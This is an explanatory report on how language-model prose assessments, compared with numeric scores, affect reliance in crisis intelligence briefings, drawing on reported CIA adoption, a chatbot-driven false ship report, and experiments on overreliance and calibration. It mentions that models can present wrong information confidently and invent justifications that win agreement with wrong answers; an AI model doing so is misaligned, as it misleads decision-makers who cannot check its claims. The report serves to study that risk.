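# Fluent language-model assessments and persuasive confidence in crisis briefings

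## What is a crisis briefing, and where do language models enter it?

A crisis briefing is a short spoken or written account of what an adversary appears to be doing, how sure the advisers are and what may happen next. It is for a leader who has to decide before all the facts are known. Satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from agents arrive in pieces, some of them wrong or planted. Somebody has to turn them into a judgment that a president or a commander can act on within hours, sometimes minutes. In *ai and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a way for decision-makers to delegate their senses and sense-making. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an intelligence service does the watching and much of the interpreting.

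Computers have had a part in that delegation for decades, mostly through aids that produce a score, a probability or a map display. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text in answer to a request, and it can deliver the whole judgment in sentences. In this report, a *numeric output* is a judgment given as a score, probability or count, without a narrative. A *prose assessment* is a judgment that a language model gives in sentences, with or without reasons. Researchers have not settled whether people give prose assessments more weight than they would give a number based on the same evidence. The question matters to anyone who briefs a leader, but most of the relevant experiments tested online volunteers, physicians or survey respondents on tasks very different from crisis decision-making.

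Crisis judgments are also difficult because they involve predicting what people will do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed AI decision aids for military commanders and distinguished such predictions from those based on physical laws. Nobody has accurate models or direct observations for predicting people, and some uncertainty about a question such as "What will the enemy do?" remains no matter how much data is available. The review also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations.

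### From raw report to leader

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs fuel trucks at two missile bases that had none a week ago, and a listening post intercepts an order recalling officers from leave. Software may process this material before any analyst sees it. The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, describes a National Security Agency program that automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort millions of intercepts and read only the relevant fraction. A language model can also summarise the intercepts that remain. The analyst then never sees what the software filtered out, and the summary can easily omit a qualifier such as "reportedly".

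The analyst considers the trucks and the recall order alongside the other evidence. In this case, the adversary holds a military exercise in the same week every year, and an agent reports that its leadership fears a strike. The analyst may now put questions to a model. The CIA already has a platform for open-source material, OSIRIS, which produces summaries and lets analysts query them through a chatbot. An analyst who asks a chatbot whether the trucks mean war, rather than just asking it to summarise ten news reports, hands over part of the judgment.

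The next step is drafting the assessment, which usually opens with its *key judgments*, a few sentences that state the main conclusions and may be all a hurried reader sees. A model can write these sentences, edit them or check them against the agency's rules for good analysis. Human reviewers and other agencies then review the text. A former briefer to the US vice president, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *What They Want to Hear*, says the United States built its system of analytic standards, layered review and ombudsmen so that leaders would hear what they need to know rather than what they want to hear. Models could weaken these safeguards even if nobody removes them. If several agencies draft with the same underlying model and overlapping data, one mistake can appear in all their drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

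A briefer then takes the assessment to the leader. In Washington, this is regularly done through the President's Daily Brief, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads. The leader can ask the briefer how good the agent is, and the briefer can answer "we don't know". A model could write the briefer's notes beforehand or supply answers to follow-up questions.

A leader can also ask a model directly. The Cipher Brief describes an ambassador or a commander who, in the half hour before a meeting, asks an AI system for an updated threat picture, tests an assumption against other scenarios and gets a "validated assessment". It does not explain who validates the assessment in that time. In this arrangement, the analyst, the reviewers and the briefer have either done their work earlier, on the material that feeds the system, or have no part in the answer.

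The chain of people who prepare briefings is under strain for reasons unrelated to AI. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* cites officials who say that the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. If the officials are right, fewer people outside the drafting agency put their names to a judgment before it reaches a decision-maker.

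### The same evidence as a number and as a paragraph

Suppose that the trucks, the recall order, the exercise and the agent's report go into two systems. The older kind of aid returns one line:

> Attack preparation: 0.35

A language model returns this:

> The adversary is likely preparing a limited missile strike in response to last week's sanctions. Over the past two days its forces have moved fuel trucks to two missile bases and recalled officers from leave, using the annual exercise as cover. The leadership fears that it will be hit first and sees the next 72 hours as its best chance to act. Moving aircraft away from forward bases now would limit the damage and signal resolve.

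The paragraph is easy to read and nothing in it is absurd. It also contains a good deal that the evidence does not.

| What the paragraph adds | The words that add it | What the evidence holds |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | "in response to last week's sanctions" | Nothing that ties the movements to sanctions |
| Intentions | "sees the next 72 hours as its best chance to act" | One agent's report of fear, with no timetable |
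| A tone of confidence | "is likely preparing" | On the older aid's estimate, odds of roughly one in three |
| A course of action | "Moving aircraft away from forward bases now" | No comparison of options, and no word on how the adversary would read the move |

Perhaps the most troubling part is how the exercise is described. The exercise is the best innocent explanation for the trucks, but calling it "cover" makes evidence against the conclusion seem to support it.

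The number also has weaknesses as a briefing. A leader who sees only 0.35 cannot tell what evidence it rests on, whereas the paragraph mentions the trucks and the recall order, and a sceptical reader can ask about both. A number can also hide disagreement. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that describes how, in May 2011, Barack Obama's advisers looked at much the same data and gave him differing estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI system blends those views into a probability of 63.7%, which looks precise but hides their disagreement. A language model could also write a better paragraph than the one above, for example by saying that the movements fit the yearly exercise at least as well as they fit an attack. The invented pair shows only how much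 room a paragraph has for extra claims, and experiments are needed to find out how readers respond to them.

### Terms for what readers do with advice

Those experiments measure several different things that people call "trust". Suppose an officer works through 20 items like this one with a machine's advice, which is right on 15 and wrong on 5.

*Reliance* is how often the officer's final answer matches the machine's. *Overreliance* is following the machine's advice when it is wrong. If the machine gets 15 of 20 items right, an officer who accepts all 15 right answers and one of the five wrong ones has used it very well. An officer who accepts only 12 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones has a serious problem. Both officers match the machine on 16 items, a reliance of 80%, so reliance alone doesn't show whether an officer is using the machine well.

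*Deference* means giving the machine's judgment more weight than one's own reading of the evidence. It is harder to measure than agreement, because an officer who studies the photographs and independently reaches the same conclusion as the machine agrees without deferring. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence, as when an officer reads "likely preparing a limited missile strike" and never checks the exercise calendar.

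*Calibration* is how closely confidence, stated or perceived, matches how often the judgment is right. An aid that assigns a probability of 0.35 to attack preparation is well calibrated if about 35 in 100 of the situations it marks that way turn out to be attack preparation. Calibration is harder to test in prose because a word like "likely" doesn't give a figure. Each reader supplies one, and may come away with more or less confidence than the evidence or the model's record justifies.

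### What officials and reporters have disclosed

The clearest official statement came from the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, at an event in Washington on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He also announced AI "coworkers" inside the platforms that analysts use. He said these would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

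Accounts of the first report differ on how much a human did. Defense One reports that the agency used AI to generate it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement. Semafor also reports that the coworkers will be in every analytic platform within two years. Neither account identifies the report's subject or its readers, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. It could have been a routine digest of foreign press or a judgment on an adversary's intentions. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico, Ellis also said that humans will go on making the important decisions. The main worry remains, because a human may base a decision on a key judgment that a model drafted.

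Adoption has progressed since April. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that Ellis told a conference on 8 September that the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, who had argued during the summer that it could not wait for a risk-free approach.

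The Cipher Brief's opinion piece makes a bolder claim, that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". It gives no source and names no agency or reader. The claim ends a paragraph about satellite imagery and video analysis, so the products may well be image reports rather than prose like the paragraph shown above. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence for any conclusion about prose.

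The most detailed case comes from a CNN investigation published in September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look and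 stopped the operation.

The story rests on four unnamed sources. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and that CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding.

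If the account is right, the second use of AI deserves as much attention as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. They seem to have learned of the chatbot only when they examined the report more closely. Because they trusted it as a military intelligence report, the episode is poor evidence that commanders defer to machines. It also doesn't show whether prose is more persuasive than numbers, since nobody knows what they would have done if given only a number, such as 0.35. It does expose a gap in the laboratory work, because an experiment that tells participants "this advice comes from an AI" cannot show how people respond when they don't know that. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered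 US-China war*, one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and officials told the network that no single set of guidelines governs the tools.

Leaders also consult chatbots themselves. On 29 October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about press reports that he had spent hours with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025. According to the letter, as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, he reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces seized the following month. The letter does not confirm those reports or show that the answer affected the operation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has been open about using a chatbot. The Business Times' *AI won’t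 replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes the outcry after he posted that he had checked with Gemini to rebut critics in a domestic dispute. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a particular danger when the user is a head of state, and warns of leaders who receive "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

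### Nuclear warning is a separate matter

All of these disclosures concern intelligence work or a leader's private queries. Ellis spoke about analysts' platforms, not warning centres, and the Chinese ship was a case of ordinary military intelligence, although the false report involved nuclear material. Nuclear early warning is a separate system in which officers have minutes to judge whether a signal is real. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track what follows, so the inputs are largely physical measurements. The message sent up the chain of command is short, and states how many missiles were detected, where they came from, where they are heading and with what confidence. Researchers' knowledge of machine advice in a nuclear emergency comes from simulated crises.

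No official quoted here places a language model in the warning chain, though any such use would be secret. A model could still affect how a warning is interpreted, even if it played no part in detecting launches. A president who hears of a possible launch will interpret the warning in light of that week's briefings on the adversary's intentions, and a model may have drafted parts of those briefings. The public does not know whether the President's Daily Brief has included model-drafted text, whether its readers would be told, or how often model-drafted judgments have proved wrong.

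## Do people follow a language model's prose more than its numbers?

A fair test would give two groups of people the same machine judgments on the same cases, one group as probabilities and the other as paragraphs. It would then count how often each group followed the machine when it was right and when it was wrong. Very few experiments do this. Most start from a bare verdict, such as "pass" or "yes", and add a paragraph of reasons for some of the participants. They can measure the effect of adding reasons to a verdict, but not how prose compares with a probability. A person who reads "pass" cannot tell whether the machine put the chance at 51% or 99%, whereas a leader who reads the 0.35 in the fuel-truck example can see that the machine rated an attack less likely than not.

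People tend to follow a verdict somewhat more often when it comes with reasons, including when the verdict is wrong. It is much less clear whether they also follow prose more than a probability, and the closest comparison so far gave opposite results for two kinds of puzzle.

### What reasons add to a bare verdict

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive wording makes people follow a model more often. The 320 participants were paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific, and their tasks were unrelated to war. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, using a short table of facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 predictions and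 learned the true answer after each one.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the outcome of each case. It was right for about two-thirds of the students and three-quarters of the incomes. One group saw only the prediction, while the other groups also read an explanation, which the researchers had requested in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or "propaganda and logical fallacies". For a student with no failed classes and two absences, the neutral text listed these facts and concluded that the student would likely pass. The propaganda version called the same student "destined to pass" and dismissed any doubt as "a baseless attack".

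The researchers expected reliance to climb with each step up in persuasiveness. Reliance did differ between the groups (p = .03, so gaps this large would appear about three times in a hundred if the wording made no difference), but not in the order they expected. Only the neutral explanation clearly raised reliance above that for the bare verdict (p = .03). The persuasive style produced a weaker rise that missed the usual threshold of .05, and the rise tapered off with the propaganda style. Readers may have found the propaganda silly, so the result is weak evidence about skilful persuasion. It does suggest that a sober explanation is enough to increase agreement with a model, without any rhetoric. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance after setting aside the difference between the two tasks.

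Accuracy did not change detectably (p = .44), even though the machine was right well over half the time and people with explanations followed it more. The likely reason is that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. People who saw only the verdict followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this gap narrowed in the explanation groups. Marusich and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and show it only in a graph, without a formal test, so someone needs to replicate it before a briefing office relies on it. The share of people who beat the machine's own accuracy was 30.0% with the verdict alone, 31.2% with the neutral explanation, 22.5% with the persuasive style and 23.8% with the propaganda, but chance could easily account for these differences.

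Participants also took much longer to answer after reading the propaganda, even though the clock started only when the last word had appeared on the screen. The times varied widely from person to person, but the delay might matter to a leader with ten minutes to decide.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, give exact figures for right and wrong answers. They asked 308 US adults, also recruited online, eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had written these beforehand with ChatGPT, telling it to argue for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation.

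| Response without links to sources | Right answer alone | Right answer explained | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave the model's answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the model's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Likelihood of asking a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

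Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated justifications for wrong answers almost as highly as those for right ones (5.51 against 5.52). The fall in follow-up questions may matter even more for a briefing. A leader who feels that the paragraph has covered the matter may never ask how good the agent is, so the briefer has no occasion to say "we don't know".

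The high rates for wrong answers may partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible from the start. People who follow a wrong answer about surprising trivia 78% of the time would not necessarily follow one about their own work as often.

An explanation can also expose a wrong answer by contradicting it, which a bare "yes" cannot do. In the Brazil question, the explanation for the wrong answer put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this kind. Participants agreed with the model in 69.7% of cases where the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of cases where it did not. The researchers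 had not planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Links to sources also lowered agreement with wrong answers.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a newer model, GPT-5.1, and a more practical task. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The model advised on every car and was right 75% of the time. Participants followed right advice more often when it came with explanations (74.6%) than when it didn't (69.9%). They rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and chance could easily produce that difference. Overall accuracy rose slightly with explanations, and the rise was barely significant on the team's preregistered one-sided test.

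Explanations helped in this experiment, but Mishra and colleagues argue that they worked by making people follow a fairly good machine more often, without making its mistakes easier to see. The best-performing group made the right decision 66.9% of the time, while someone who accepted every piece of advice would have been right 75% of the time.

In the same study, some participants saw the overall advice broken down into two verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, seeing them raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong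 advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them had almost no effect. Both verdicts came from GPT-5.1, in separate requests. A leader could make the same mistake with two matching summaries written by one model.

An early study found no clear effect of reasons at all. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 Berkeley students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. Students stated how likely they thought each option was before and after the advice, which allowed him to measure how far the advice moved them:

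> weight on advice = (confidence after − confidence before) ÷ (1 − confidence before)

The weight a student gives the chatbot's advice is the share of the available distance they move toward it. A student who raises option B from 40% to 70% after the chatbot recommends it has moved 30 of the 60 points available, a weight of 0.5. This measures deference better than counting matching answers because it accounts for the student's initial view. Adding a written justification to the advice raised the weight by 0.057, with a standard error of 0.058, on a baseline of roughly 0.33. The data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.17, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Students who received justifications were also better at recognising correct advice. Unlike most readers of intelligence, they learned the right answer after every question and could win money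 for accuracy. They erred mainly by giving the chatbot too little weight, and Zhang calculates that trusting it more would have raised their scores.

### When more agreement means worse decisions

These studies show that relying more on the machine helps people on the items it gets right and hurts them on the items it gets wrong, so the overall effect depends on how often it is right.

Suppose that officers must choose between two readings of each case, "attack preparation" and "exercise", with a machine's advice. The following rates are invented. Officers who read the advice as prose follow 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. Officers who read it as a number follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice lands on the right answer, so prose readers are correct on 20% of the items where the machine is wrong and number readers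 on 40%. If *p* is the share of items on which the machine is right, then:

> accuracy with prose = 0.90*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)
>
> accuracy with numbers = 0.80*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

Prose gains 10 points on items where the machine is right and loses 20 points on items where it is wrong. If *p* is the share of items the machine gets right, the gain outweighs the loss only if 0.10*p* is larger than 0.20(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds.

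| Machine is right on | Accuracy with prose | Accuracy with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 66.7% of items | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 75% of items | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| 90% of items | 83.0% | 76.0% |

The prose readers behave the same way in every row. But an evaluator who tested them with a machine that is right 90% of the time would recommend prose, while one who tested them with a machine that is right half the time would advise against it. A model might be very good at summarising foreign newspapers and little better than chance at judging what a rival leader intends to do. A briefing office that approved prose because of the newspaper summaries would then also be using it for judgments of intent, where the model's accuracy is below the threshold.

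The same calculation works on real data. The threshold is the loss on wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on right advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the machine was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, so they would improve accuracy overall with any machine that is right more than about 29% of the time. The car-price figures give a threshold of about 33%, although the loss there was too small to distinguish from zero. Both estimates are rough, and both compare an explained verdict with a bare one, not with a probability. Still, they count against the idea that explanations generally make decisions worse. But Marusich and colleagues' participants gained nothing measurable from explanations, with a machine that was right about 70% of the time.

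No leader would treat every mistake as equally bad, as the calculation so far does. Suppose that missing a real attack is five times as bad as raising a needless alarm, and that officers follow the advice at the same rates as before. When the machine warns of an attack, an officer who wrongly follows it raises a needless alarm, and one who wrongly rejects it misses an attack. Prose makes the worse mistake rarer and the less serious one more common, so it is better as long as more than about 29% of the warnings are right. When the machine reports that the movements are only an exercise, an officer who wrongly follows it misses an attack, so prose is better only if more than about 91% of such reports are right.

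A leader who fears a mistaken strike more than a missed warning would set the higher threshold for warnings instead. In either case, the leader needs to know what kind of wrong advice people are following, and a single figure for "overreliance" doesn't show that. None of the studies here weighed errors by their consequences, and their participants lost at most a small bonus for a mistake.

### Explanations against probabilities

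In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with probabilities. Their participants were university students in science and engineering who earned money for each correct answer. The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of wrong machine answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one. Error recovery is harder when there are many options, because a person can see that the machine is wrong and still pick another wrong answer.

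In the first comparison, 100 students attempted visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The machine was right on 60% of the puzzles. One group worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw the machine's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option. Students who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw the machine's answer each solved more than twice that share, with no significant difference in accuracy between them.

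Students recovered from 16.2% of errors when they had written explanations and 37.5% when they had probabilities. The difference favors probabilities but rests on very little data. Each group had 20 students who each faced four wrong answers, so the percentages represent about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The overall test across the four kinds of help just missed significance (p = .055).

A bigger problem is that the two formats came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, produced the probabilities. The team also chose the ten puzzles separately for each format. The students who read explanations may have faced mistakes that were harder to spot. DCNet also often spread its probabilities across several options, so its display could show uncertainty.

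The second comparison found a difference in the opposite direction. It gave 80 students, in four groups, short arguments to analyse from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities for the same questions, which makes the comparison between formats cleaner. Its answers were again right on six items in ten.

| Task and format | Followed right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
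|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The figure of about 57% follows from the two rates beside it and the machine's 60% accuracy. At those visual-puzzle rates, people would do better with explanations than with probabilities only if the machine were right more than about 72% of the time. The LSAT has no such threshold, because people who read the model's explanations did better both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. They were also the only group to beat the machine's 60% accuracy, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

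The LSAT result is the best evidence that prose can improve judgment as well as win agreement, but it has weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy, probably because one was copied by mistake. Their follow-up comparisons support the advantage in accuracy, so the advantage in error recovery is less certain. The prose was also compared with unreliable probabilities. ChatGPT-5 stated them on request, nobody checked them against its past accuracy, and it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Well-calibrated probabilities might have done much better, but the experiment cannot show how much.

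The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, so its explanations may have given readers information about the right answer even when the model chose a wrong one. The sample paragraph on the fuel trucks, by contrast, gives only one account of events.

In a smaller study by the same team, students became more confident after seeing an explanation of the machine's answer, but no more accurate. The 27 master's students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the machine's answer, then the explanation, and could revise their choice at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little after the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

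Prose may not account for all of that rise, because the figures combine written explanations with heatmaps. There was also no group that thought about the puzzle a third time without new material, and the extra thinking might itself have raised confidence. When the machine disagreed with them, students with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the machine's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence. If leaders behave similarly, they will rely on the machine most for the countries and weapons they know least about. That would be sensible if the machine is reliable on those subjects, but leaders are also least able to judge its reliability there.

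### Whether a reader can check the prose

Explanations did well on the LSAT and badly on the visual puzzles, plausibly because a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. The question contains everything needed to answer it, in the same language as the explanation. With a grid of shapes, the reader has to turn each sentence back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason, but they cannot separate it from other causes because the model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities all changed between the two tasks. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) draws a related distinction between justifications that win agreement and those that help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that making errors easier to spot requires outside information suited to the subject.

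A crisis assessment uses ordinary language, as an LSAT question does, but most of its evidence is outside the text. A leader can notice that a paragraph contradicts itself, as Kim and colleagues' participants sometimes did, but cannot tell from the paragraph whether the adversary really "sees the next 72 hours as its best chance to act". The visual puzzles may be a better guide than the LSAT questions on that point, although neither task is much like intelligence work.

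Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use a model's verdict when they can easily check the evidence behind it. They gave 208 online participants eight claims of the kind that professional fact-checkers handle, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. All participants saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. One group saw only this. A second group also read a paragraph justifying the verdict, and a third read a paragraph explaining why the model was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, with up to five minutes per claim.

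Every group in the experiment saw the number, and two also saw a paragraph of prose. This is closer to the choice a briefing office faces than a test of prose against numbers would be. Participants used the verdict 54.2% of the time with the number alone, 57.8% with the justification and 51.8% with the explanation of uncertainty, differences that could be due to chance (p = .164). For wrong verdicts, the rates were 35.5%, 39.5% and 32.1%, and again the format made no clear difference. Participants did respond to the number. Across the three groups, they used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the model's certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same experiment, adds that the paragraphs did not change how confident people were in their decisions (p = .652).

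Prose did change how much people read. Of the participants who had only the number, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also had a paragraph. Many readers seem to have treated the paragraph as a substitute for at least one of the documents. Their decisions were not significantly worse, perhaps because most still opened something and because they could always choose to do more research. A leader who has to answer within minutes may not have time for more research. The harm from skipping a document would also appear only when that document contradicted the paragraph, as the exercise calendar did in the fuel-truck case.

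## Do numbers carry an authority of their own?

Many people who work on intelligence think numbers are more dangerous than words, because a word like "likely" is openly vague while a leader may mistake a percentage for a measurement. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to show how likely something is. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, left out figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes both documents and calls this worry the "illusions of rigor" argument. If the argument is right, leaders could give more undue deference to the line "Attack preparation: 0.35" than to the paragraph about fuel trucks, because the line looks like an instrument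 reading.

### Exact figures from thin evidence

*False precision* means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports, as with the 63.7% in the imagined bin Laden briefing. Showing from a track record that an aid's "63.7%" differs from 60% would take roughly 700 comparable cases with known outcomes, because in a smaller set a gap of 3.7 points could easily be luck. No intelligence service has a record of 700 comparable compounds, but a president who sees the decimal point may assume that the figure is based on a similar record. A rounder figure such as 0.35 can also be a guess.

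The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *illusion of validity* for the confidence people feel when evidence fits a conclusion well, even if that kind of evidence predicts badly. A threat score can encourage this confidence by adding up signals that aren't independent and showing the leader only the total. For example, fuel trucks and recalled officers both raise the score, but an annual military exercise would explain both, so the second signal adds much less than it seems to.

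### The pull of the word "algorithm"

The best-known evidence that people favour calculated advice predates chatbots. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them a second estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. The estimate was in fact the average of 415 people's guesses.

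On much the same measure that Zhang used, participants moved 45% of the way toward the number when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought people had. Their confidence also rose about twice as much with the algorithm label. People also gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's when they predicted how songwould rank on a chart (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics who study judgment to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they forecast the opposite, that people would prefer the human advice.

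This supports the case against numbers, but less than it might seem to. Both groups saw a number, so the experiments measured the influence of the source, not the format. Labeling a paragraph "AI" might increase its influence just as much. The increase might also be smaller, because when participants defined an algorithm, the most common kind of answer (42%) described mathematics, equations or calculation, and a chatbot that writes fluent sentences may not make people think of these.

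Participants did not defer completely to the algorithm either. In a follow-up experiment with 671 people, some learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 others. They should have adopted it almost entirely, but they moved only 34% of the way toward it. On the other hand, when people had to stake a bonus on either their own estimate or a statistical model's, before seeing either, 66% chose the model.

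The one professional group in the series behaved differently. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security, and 301 online volunteers, numeric advice on questions such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The volunteers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the volunteers. Subject matter may also limit the effect. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people avoided algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective, and judging what a rival leader intends may well seem subjective. The attraction experiment suggests the opposite, so it is unclear whether subject matter limits the effect.

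### What "serious possibility" meant

The argument for words assumes that readers recognise how vague the words are. An episode from 1951 suggests that readers may not, and that writers may not either. That March, a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to approve the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was "somewhat jolted", because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

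Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had gone through the estimate together and approved the sentence, and nobody noticed that it covered almost opposite forecasts until an outsider asked.

The Bay of Pigs is the more famous case. By a much-repeated account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised President Kennedy in 1961 that the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles had a "fair chance" of success. The officer behind the phrase had meant that failure was more likely, but it read as encouragement. The landing failed within days. Kennedy had many other reasons to go ahead, so the phrase alone does not explain his decision, but a figure below 50% would have been hard to read as encouragement.

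Kent's remedy was a short table that tied a few phrases to odds:

| Phrase | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | give or take about 10 |
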